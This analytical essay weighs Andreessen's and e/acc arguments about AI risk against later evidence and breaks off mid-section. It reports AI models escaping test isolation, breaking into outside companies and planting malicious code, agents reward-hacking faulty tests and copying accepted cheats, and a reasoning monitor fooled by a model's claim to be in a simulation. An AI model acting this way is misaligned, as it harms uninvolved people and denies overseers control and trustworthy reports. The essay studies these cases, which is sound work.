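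Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected the disclaimer the day after the manifesto came out. Sowell's account of the constrained vision in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987) also counts against it. He wrote that people with the constrained vision look for trade-offs, while those with the unconstrained vision look for solutions. Andreessen promises solutions, writing that whatever the real-world problem, "we can invent technology that will solve it". He also paraphrases the *Futurist Manifesto* of 1909, by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, another of his patron saints, and calls on technology to be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". Marinetti, who went on to co-write the founding manifesto of Italian fascism, did not hold a constrained vision.

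In the interview with Pethokoukis, Andreessen answered the charge by saying that he expects a better world, not a perfect one. He said that people and their technologies are "deeply flawed" and that improvement comes through small changes. This is a reasonable position. A commitment to testing ideas would also guard against error if he applied it to his own, but he does not say what result would change his mind about any of them.

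In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), Marc Andreessen says almost nothing about catastrophe. The words "existential risk" appear only in his list of names for what he calls a demoralisation campaign against technology. He writes that he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", but gives no reason for ruling out apocalypse. He says that vaccines solved pandemics and AI will help with them, and calls the economic disruption from Covid "temporary". On nuclear weapons, he quotes with approval an American official who in 1953 called them "our main shield against the barbarians". He does not consider a nuclear war, an engineered virus or an AI that its makers cannot control. For technologies that might kill millions, he offers only the general claim that more technology will solve the problem.

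### How the authors have restated their views

Andreessen has not withdrawn any of this. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued the podcast episode in which he and Horowitz discuss the manifesto. But he has become more openly political. In 2023 he called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Nine months later, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared in *The Little Tech Agenda* that American technological supremacy was "a first class political issue on par with any other". They also named bad government policies as the greatest threat to startups, whereas Andreessen had blamed bad ideas in the manifesto.

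The founders of e/acc have softened their tone more than their conclusions. Bayeslord, quoted in The New Atlantis, complained that people thought the movement opposed work on aligning AI. "Reliability engineering is valuable work," he wrote, though he still wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". Verdon has increasingly talked about who controls AI. The headline of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) is a question about whether there should be a Second Amendment for AI, a reference to the American right to bear arms. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Verdon and Buterin about whether anyone can or should steer the technology.

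In his fullest recent account, a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold, Verdon now says that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest. He proposes spreading the technology as widely as possible, partly through open-source models. This is more specific than anything in the notes, because he identifies both a hazard and a measure against it. But wide distribution does nothing about a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands.

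He also thinks that worrying about disaster helps to cause it, because people bring about what they expect. There is some truth in this, since a laboratory that studies how to make viruses deadlier may let one escape. But thinking about disaster can also help prevent it. Engineers put safety valves on air tanks because they had thought hard about how tanks burst.

Verdon praised variance, and Hsu raised the natural objection that people could welcome variety and still try to cut off the small chance of a disaster for humanity. Verdon replied that you "can't make that trade", because great innovations also come from the extreme outcomes. But investors make that trade all the time, since limited liability caps a shareholder's losses at what she put in and leaves her possible gains uncapped. Drug companies make it too when they begin a trial with a few volunteers.

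The moral theory has changed too. Verdon still wants to derive what is good from physics, and he objects to counting pleasure and pain because, he says, suffering is "not even an objective thing" from a physical standpoint. He measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses *P* watts scores (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10. Humanity scores about 0.73, and doubling its power use would add 0.03. The score depends only on power, so an uninhabited planet of automated factories would rank as high as a planet full of happy people that used the same amount. Power use can be measured physically, but Verdon's preference for a higher score is still a value judgement.

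His slogan "accelerate or die" means that those who slow down will lose to those who don't. This is a stronger argument than an appeal to the will of the universe, because most people want to survive. He told Hsu that he was trying to "maximize the coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it lasts. If that is the aim, speed is only a means, and a civilisation that grew slowly for a million years would be better than one that grew fast and destroyed itself after a thousand.

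Verdon answers that slow civilisations die too. He imagines one that turns against technology and then cannot deflect an asteroid. But such disasters are very rare. If the annual risk of extinction from all natural causes is below one in 87,000, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought probable, a century of delay would add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. By Verdon's own measure, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of a man-made end to civilisation by more than that. He could reply that stopping AI for a century might require the worldwide tyranny he fears most. He also might not count it as the end of civilisation if machines outlived us and carried on.

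## Andreessen's answers to AI catastrophe and how they have fared since 2023

Andreessen's manifesto has almost nothing on catastrophe, but he had addressed the subject directly four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). In that essay he went through the main fears about AI one at a time and rejected most of them. He said that month that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, *Fortune*, 2023). The heads of the leading AI companies had just endorsed the statement about the risk of extinction. In January 2026 his firm reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast episode in which he defends the essay.

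Parts of the essay are about jobs, inequality and censorship. On catastrophe he makes five claims:

- AI will not decide to kill us, because it is not alive and has no goals.
- The fear that it might is unscientific, because nobody can test it.
- Bad people will use AI to do bad things. He accepts that this danger is real, but says that existing criminal law covers nearly everything they might do.
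- The same technology can protect people, so governments and companies should use it for defence.
- The greatest danger is that China will dominate AI.

Andreessen also divides supporters of regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "bootleggers", though he concedes that their arguments need an answer whatever their motives.

The essay ends with a five-part plan:

1. Big AI companies should build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments should not protect them from competition.
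2. Startups should be free to do the same, with no government help and no protected rivals.
3. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers at all.
4. Governments and companies should work together to use AI for society's defence in every area of risk, and against disease, malnutrition and climate change as well.
5. The United States and its allies should use their companies, scientists and governments to achieve global dominance in AI, including in China.

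Only the fourth part is a safeguard against misuse, and no part deals with an AI that its makers cannot control. That omission is reasonable if such an AI is impossible, which depends largely on whether Andreessen is right that AI has no goals of its own.

### Does an AI have to be alive to have goals?

Andreessen calls the idea that AI could decide to kill us a "category error". He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is only mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

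This argument is convincing only if a goal has to be a feeling. The worry about AI requires goals only in the sense that a system picks actions because they bring about a certain result, and tries others when those fail. A chess program is not alive and presumably feels nothing about winning, but it chooses moves that lead to checkmate, and if you block one attack it searches for another.

Processes other than evolution can also produce such a system. Companies train AI agents partly by reinforcement learning, which means letting a model attempt a task many times and adjusting it to make whatever worked more likely. A model that gives up at the first obstacle scores badly, so this training favours persistence even if nobody asked for it.

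### Belrose and Pope's case for easy control

Two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, made a much better argument for Andreessen's conclusion in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They argued that people can shape what an AI system tries to do far more reliably than they can with a child or a pet. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Pope gave a similar figure in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, where he said many of the arguments people made before real AI existed had turned out to be totally wrong.

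Their reasoning has six main steps:

1. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. Nobody can do this to a brain.
2. Training acts directly on those numbers, which are called weights. For each weight *w*, the computer works out how the network's error *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

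   *w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The number *η* sets the size of the step. Parents have no such tool, and can only reward or punish a child and hope the child learns the right lesson. If an AI were secretly planning murder, the plan would take up parts of the network that could be doing useful work, so training should dismantle it. Developers control everything an AI sees during training and can reset its memory, so they can run the same test thousands of times. Most children grow up reasonably decent although their parents have only crude methods, so AI systems should turn out at least as well with better ones. Each generation of controllable AI can also help people control the next.

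This argument is much stronger than the one about toasters, because it includes the premise that AI can have goals and offers a way people might choose them. But it shows only that developers can make a network good at whatever *L* measures. Suppose a coding model scores highly whenever its program passes a set of tests. If honest programs pass 60% of the time, and programs that recognise the tests and return the expected answers pass 90% of the time, training will push the model towards cheating. Training wouldn't remove the cheating as wasted effort, because cheating raises the score. Direct access to the weights makes the problem worse, because it makes training so effective.

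The sixth step also requires very high reliability. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing good behaviour on to the next, the chance that it survives 20 generations is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Developers can improve these odds by correcting failures, but only if they notice them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, accepts that an AI will be able to work out what people want, and says nobody ever disputed this. He thinks this does not mean the AI will care about what they want, just as a con artist can understand his victims well without caring about them.

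Byrnes found many of the optimistic claims plausible for systems trained like today's language models. He doubted they would hold for an AI that keeps changing its own weights as it works, as a brain does, because the results of an experiment on such a system may no longer apply a day later. Belrose denied that the case for optimism depends on AI resembling a language model, as long as developers can adjust the system directly.

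Byrnes was more worried that people would not use an easy method even if they had one. Somebody may well build an AI determined to make money or win a war. Almost any such goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and if nobody can switch the AI off, so AIs with very different goals could seek the same dangerous means. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

### The break-ins of 2026

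In 2023 nobody could give an example of an AI agent that had done serious harm while pursuing a goal. That changed on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and then reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 records of its own tests and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. A later search found a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

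In September Anthropic published an assessment of how the models had behaved. Each was doing a security exercise that required it to find hidden text on a target computer in a made-up scenario. The models were told they had no internet access, but because of a configuration mistake they did. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours.

The models made different errors:

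- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional one.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a copy, and broke into outsiders' accounts. It stopped when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually carried on.
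- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.
- Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It put malicious code in a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and then got into a security company's database.

In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that it should not have relied on those statements. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise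 that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the models were biased in their reasoning, interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and reckless in pursuing the task. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so the outside investigation it has commissioned from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, will be important. The agreement gives METR wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks.

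Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, regards both companies' cases mainly as failures of containment, which ordinary security practice could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have stopped its four incidents. But a toaster, to which Andreessen compared AI, needs no containment. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took actions that nobody had authorised.

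Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals has therefore proved wrong in the sense that matters for safety. These models pursued a result for hours, found ways around obstacles and harmed people who had nothing to do with the exercise. His narrower claim, that AI will not decide to kill humanity, has not been disproved. The models were trying to finish a task that people had given them, and their faults look more like overzealousness than hostility.

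The evidence for Belrose and Pope's argument is mixed. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that extra alignment training reduced biased reasoning. Both findings suggest that developers can shape these systems. But Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release, and it could not find a single root cause even though it could inspect every weight and all the training data. One type of monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

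Two kinds of evidence would do most to settle the question. The pessimists' case would be much stronger if investigators found a capable model hiding its actions or pursuing a goal nobody had given it, outside an experiment designed to produce that behaviour. Belrose and Pope would look right if the rate of harmful actions fell close to zero as models became more capable, in tests the models could not tell from real work.

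### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly use AI agents in teams, and a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code that merely returned the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' programs, most of them labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

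| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem, then a new problem with an empty record | 32% |

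These figures are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat copied it anyway.

Agents began cheating even without seeing another agent cheat. In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 single agents who read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. The agents who read it seem to have treated a description of how the system worked as permission to break its rules.

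Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, although some neighbours may have cheated independently because they faced the same tempting problem. When the networks were given a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

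Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

The agents copied what worked and what the system appeared to approve, as people often do, and were not plotting anything. This still weakens Andreessen's assurance that people control AI, because people had written a clear rule and most of the agents that saw an accepted cheat broke it. It is also a problem for anyone who tests models one at a time, because a tester who saw the 7% would not have known that the same model could reach 94%.

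The results also give Belrose and Pope some support. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its true cheating rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.5%, but the other models' rates were far higher. Differences in training may explain the gap, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than an OpenAI model. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so nobody yet knows how often such cheating happens in ordinary work.

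### Can anyone test the danger?

Andreessen complained in 2023 that people who feared AI could not explain what would prove them wrong. "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" he asked. The question was fair, and few of them had a precise answer at the time.

Several parts of the fear can now be tested. Vaid recorded predictions before each experiment, and any of them could have proved wrong. Anthropic tests how often its models take harmful actions, how they weigh evidence and whether monitors catch them. The company has also set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is about as close as anyone has come to marking a danger zone. The threshold matters because AI that quickly improves its successors could leave people too little time to test each one.

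In its *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. OpenAI has also published evidence about its own research. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this evidence similar to Anthropic's but less alarming.

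Outsiders have trouble checking all this. Anthropic gave METR access to a great deal of private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version because it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It also found that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still be unsure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had to rely on Anthropic's own report for *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had the right to block their review, though it removed nothing.

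A more basic weakness of the tests is that nobody can be sure what the newer models would do if they thought the victims were real. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, these models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Andreessen's complaint no longer holds in general, but it still applies to the worst case. No one can safely test whether an AI far more capable than people would escape their control, because the test itself might cause the disaster. But he also writes that there is "no question" that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's, and nobody can test that forecast in advance either. To improve on the present position, companies would need to set their thresholds in advance, let outsiders publish the evidence, and commit to a particular response when a model crosses a threshold.

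### What criminal law can and cannot prevent

Andreessen agreed that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but said every proposed misuse he knew of was already illegal. Since hacking, theft and making biological weapons are crimes, he argued, the police could prevent them where possible and prosecutors could deal with the rest. Lawmakers could ban any new harmful uses.

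This is a good answer for fraud and most hacking. The harm from each crime is limited, victims can often recover, and the sentence may deter the next thief. It failed in the 2001 anthrax attacks, when someone mailed letters that killed five people in the United States, even though making a biological weapon could already bring a life sentence. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on its main suspect, the army scientist Bruce Ivins, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. In 2002 Congress tightened the rules on which laboratories and people could hold dangerous germs, which made sense because criminal penalties had not been enough.

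Punishment deters only people who expect to be caught and who mind being punished. Most people do mind, but AI could give more of those who don't the skill to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the skill to cause a certain catastrophe, and that one person in a million would do it whatever the penalty. The expected number of culprits is 0.01. If AI gave the skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100, and if the police stopped 99% of them, one would still get through. A deterrent that works well for a small group of experts may therefore not be enough when many more people have the same skill.

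Optimists can reply that skill is only one barrier. A would-be poisoner also needs equipment, materials and practice, and AI may not help much with those. Researchers can study this by comparing how well novices do harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI. If AI helps only a little, Andreessen's answer is much stronger than these figures suggest.

If the help is large, the most obvious place to prevent harm is in the AI itself. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build in and how they test them. Anthropic's own results partly support him. The models in the four incidents were running without the safeguards used in the company's public products, and Anthropic found that these safeguards would have blocked the three main incidents. This is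 a problem for Andreessen's plan for open-source AI, because anyone who downloads a model can usually remove such safeguards.

Andreessen also did not consider a gap in the law. He wrote about bad people who use AI, but in 2026 models attacked real companies without anyone intending it. The main US law against computer break-ins applies to people who intentionally gain access without permission, and a court cannot imprison a model. Victims might be able to sue for damages, which would help a company whose database was stolen but would not remedy a pandemic.

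### The plan for defence

Andreessen argues that whatever makes AI dangerous in the hands of criminals also makes it powerful in the hands of the people trying to stop them. He wants it used in "cyberdefense, in biological defense, in hunting terrorists". His most specific proposal is to counter fake videos with digital signatures. A camera or publisher can sign a recording with a secret code, and anyone with the matching public code can check that nobody has altered it since.

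| Question | The plan in general | Signed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| What hazard? | "Bad people doing bad things with AI" | Fake people and fake videos |
| What measure? | Use AI to strengthen society's defences | Cryptographic signatures |
| Who must act? | "Governments working in partnership with the private sector" | Not specified |
| When? | Not specified | Not specified |
| How can anyone check? | Not specified | Anyone can verify a signature |

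Signed recordings are at least a partly specified safeguard, but they address one of the milder dangers in the essay. A signature shows only where a recording came from, so an honest witness with an ordinary phone would still have trouble proving that a video was real. For biological attacks, where failure could be catastrophic, the plan offers only a general aim. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, asked who would do the work.

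This is a pity, because using AI for defence is probably the best idea in the essay. Its success depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which is likely to vary. A company can fix a software flaw within days of finding it, but even a vaccine that AI designed overnight would need trials and factories while the virus spread. Kurzweil's analogy with antivirus software had the same weakness. The defence has to be ready before the first attack, and Andreessen doesn't make anyone responsible for preparing it.

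### Rivalry with China

Andreessen considers Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". He thinks the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad through its telephone networks, loans and apps. His answer is a slogan taken from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." A month after the essay, Fortune (2023) reported that he thought AI could lead either to a paradise without labour or to an authoritarian nightmare.

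The fear that China will dominate AI is reasonable. Its government already uses AI for surveillance on a huge scale, and few people outside the country would want it to control the most powerful technology in the world. But this does not necessarily justify building AI as fast as possible.

Slowing down is worth it when *aC* is greater than *bD*, where *a* is how much it would reduce the chance of losing control of AI, *b* is how much it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance, and *C* and *D* are how bad those two outcomes would be. Andreessen believes that AI cannot escape control, so for him *a* is zero and racing is always better. But suppose losing control would be ten times as bad as Chinese dominance, and slowing down raised the chance of that dominance by five percentage points. Slowing down would then be worth it if it cut the risk of losing control by more than half a percentage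 point. A country would not win by building an AI that nobody can control, so the argument about China depends on the argument about goals, and has weakened along with it.

The size of America's lead affects *b*. If Chinese developers were a year behind, a six-week delay would use up a small part of the lead, but a two-year delay would probably lose it unless China slowed down too. The case for full speed is therefore strongest if the lead is very short, but Andreessen does not estimate how long it is.

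Andreessen's goals also conflict here. He wants American dominance and no barriers to open-source AI, but whatever American developers release openly is available to China the same day. He could reply that openness makes American technology the world's standard. That argument has some force for ordinary software, but it is less convincing for a capability he would not want the Chinese government to have.

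In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies accepted that rivalry was a serious problem but drew the opposite conclusion to Andreessen's. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for them to slow automated AI research together. One signatory warned that doing this badly could make things worse.

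Reagan's record supports negotiating limits with a rival more than Andreessen might like. He outspent the Soviet Union on weapons, but in 1987 he also signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites. Inspectors could count missiles, but nobody has yet shown that they could reliably check what AI systems another country is training. Unless they can, the United States will have to choose between racing China and trusting it, and the rivalry will remain the most persuasive of Andreessen's reasons for developing AI quickly.

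## Whether delay costs more lives than it saves

One argument for building AI quickly, which doesn't depend on rivalry with China, is that AI could save lives, so people die while they wait for it. Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that the deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported the claim the next day and noted that he was about to attend a forum on AI held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader.

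Andreessen says that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He argues that letting people die from causes AI could have fixed amounts to killing them. He also claims, without giving figures, that slowing AI causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Letting die and killing

Murder normally means killing someone on purpose. A regulator who delays an AI system doesn't kill the patients it might have cured, and she doesn't want them to die.

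Philosophers disagree about how much the difference between killing and letting die matters. In 1975 James Rachels imagined two men who would each inherit money if a young cousin died. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was just as bad as Smith, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Even if he was right, his example differs from delaying AI. Jones wants the boy dead and could save him without endangering anyone, whereas someone who delays AI for fear that it will kill people is trying to prevent deaths.

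Drug approval is a closer comparison. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, almost all outside the United States. If it had been safe and life-saving, people would have died because of her delay. People could fairly have called her decision a bad one, but hardly anyone would have called it murder.

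Andreessen's standard would also make far more people culpable than he intends. Anyone who buys a luxury car could have spent the money on malaria nets, which save a life for a few thousand dollars. A company that launched an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone would be responsible for causing, not just allowing, 82 million expected deaths. Fortune (2023) made a similar point when the manifesto came out, asking about the lives that AI could end.

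The arithmetic deserves a more serious answer. Caution can certainly kill, as the reactor closures in Japan and Germany probably did.

### The break-even calculation

According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths. The benefits would arrive gradually, but delaying the whole process by a year would still lose one year of the full eventual benefit.

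Now suppose that the delay also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. It breaks even when the expected lives saved equal the lives lost:

*r* × *N* = *f* × *D*

Here *r* is the reduction in the chance of extinction, *N* is the world's population, *f* is the share of deaths that AI would prevent and *D* is the number of deaths a year. With these figures, *r* is 6.2 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.076 percentage points (roughly one chance in 1,300). The United Nations projects a population nearer 8.3 billion for 2026, which lowers *r* only to 0.075 percentage points.

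Whether a year could achieve this depends on the initial risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, a year's delay has to remove about one sixty-sixth of it to make up for the deaths the delay causes. If the risk is 0.1%, the delay has to remove about three-quarters of it, and below 0.076%, even removing all of it would not be enough. Andreessen's arithmetic is therefore sound if AI has almost no chance of escaping control, but it depends entirely on his arguments for that claim.

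The delay may also cause fewer deaths than this calculation implies. Fortune asked whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and a government could restrict the largest general models while leaving specialised medical ones alone. The harm is also smaller when the delay is short. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's six-week training delay of November 2026 to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If it postpones the benefits by three days, it breaks even if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0006 percentage points.

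However, a delay could raise the risk of catastrophe if it let a less careful developer take the lead. More people could then die both from waiting longer for the technology's benefits and from the greater risk.

### Years of life and people not yet born

Counting years of life is fairer than counting deaths, which gives equal weight to the deaths of a five-year-old and a 95-year-old, even though medicine can only postpone death. Suppose that each person whom AI saves would live another 15 years, while extinction would take an average of 40 years from everyone alive, because it would kill the young as well as the old. The break-even point then falls to about 0.028 percentage points.

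Bostrom expects much more from superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. He supposes that it could end ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average. This strengthens the case against delay, but only up to a point, because everyone who dies during the delay loses 1,400 years, and so does everyone who dies in an extinction that the delay could have prevented. The 1,400 therefore cancels out, and a year's delay saves more life than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points, the share of people who die in a year.

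| What counts | Cost of a year's delay | Cost of extinction | Break-even fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6.2 million | 8.2 billion | 0.076 |
| Lives, if AI prevents all deaths | 62 million | 8.2 billion | 0.76 |
| Years of life, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths and adds 15 years each | 93 million | 328 billion | 0.028 |
| Years of life, if AI ends ageing | 87 billion | 11.5 trillion | 0.76 |
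| Lives, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths and 100 billion future people count | 6.2 million | 108 billion | 0.006 |

The last row adds about as many future people as have lived so far. A delay would hardly affect most of them, but extinction would prevent them all from being born. If humanity lasted for a million years, the number would be far larger and the break-even point would be close to zero. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, recalls in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom himself wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, which is more than the number of people who die in a year.

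The answer therefore depends most on whether future people count. If only the living count, the share of deaths that AI would prevent matters more than whether we measure lives or years of life. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, think democratic governments should not use the argument from future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

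Counting future people doesn't settle the matter in favour of delay. Their existence depends on humanity surviving every danger, not just AI, and slower progress might leave people exposed to the others for longer.

### How faster growth could make survival likelier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund focused on AI, first set out a formal version of this argument in 2020. He later developed it with the economist Philip Trammell. In the simplest model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, *δ*, depends only on how advanced technology is. Adding up the yearly risks over all future time gives the total risk *X*, and the chance that humanity survives is

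*S* = e^(−*X*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society must spend 50 years at a level of technology with a risk of 0.1% a year and then 50 years at a level with a risk of 0.3%, after which it is safe. Its total risk is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2, so its chance of survival is about 82%. If it develops twice as fast, it spends 25 years at each level, which halves its total risk and raises its chance of survival to about 90%. But between the 26th year and the 50th, the faster society faces three times the yearly risk of the slower one, and would look reckless to anyone who compared them then.

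A society that stopped at the first level would face a 0.1% risk of destroying itself every year, and would be certain to do so eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

This argument requires the risk to fall eventually, which the simple model takes for granted. Their second model tries to explain why it would. Technology *A* sets how much a society could consume, and the society actually consumes a share *x* of that, giving up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for early detection of pandemics. The yearly risk is

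*δ* = *k* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

The constant *k* sets the scale of the risk, *α* sets how strongly technology raises it, and *β* sets how strongly restraint lowers it. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 2, doubling *A* doubles the risk, and halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. So a society that doubled its technology and put all the extra output into safety would consume as much as before and face half the risk.

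How much a society gives up depends on *γ*, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility from consuming *C* is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−*γ*) − 1) / (1 − *γ*)

or the logarithm of *C* if *γ* is 1. With a logarithm, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With *γ* = 2 the formula becomes 1 − 1/*C*, so going from 2 to 4 adds 0.25, going from 4 to 8 adds 0.125, and no fortune can take utility above 1. A rich society then has little to gain from more consumption and a great deal to lose from a catastrophe.

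Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who discounts the future at a rate *ρ* and makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety. At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and existential risk rises. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the risk falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

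In their simulation, *γ* is 1.5, growth and *ρ* are both 2% a year, and the yearly risk is now 0.1%. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

On the same figures, one more year at a risk of 0.1% lowers the chance of survival by about 0.065 percentage points, so even someone who cares only about the long-term future has a reason to avoid delay. A one-year delay to all technology would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.065 percentage points. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner took the 0.1% from a 2007 review of climate economics, and nobody has measured it.

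### When faster growth does not help

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe several cases in which their result fails:

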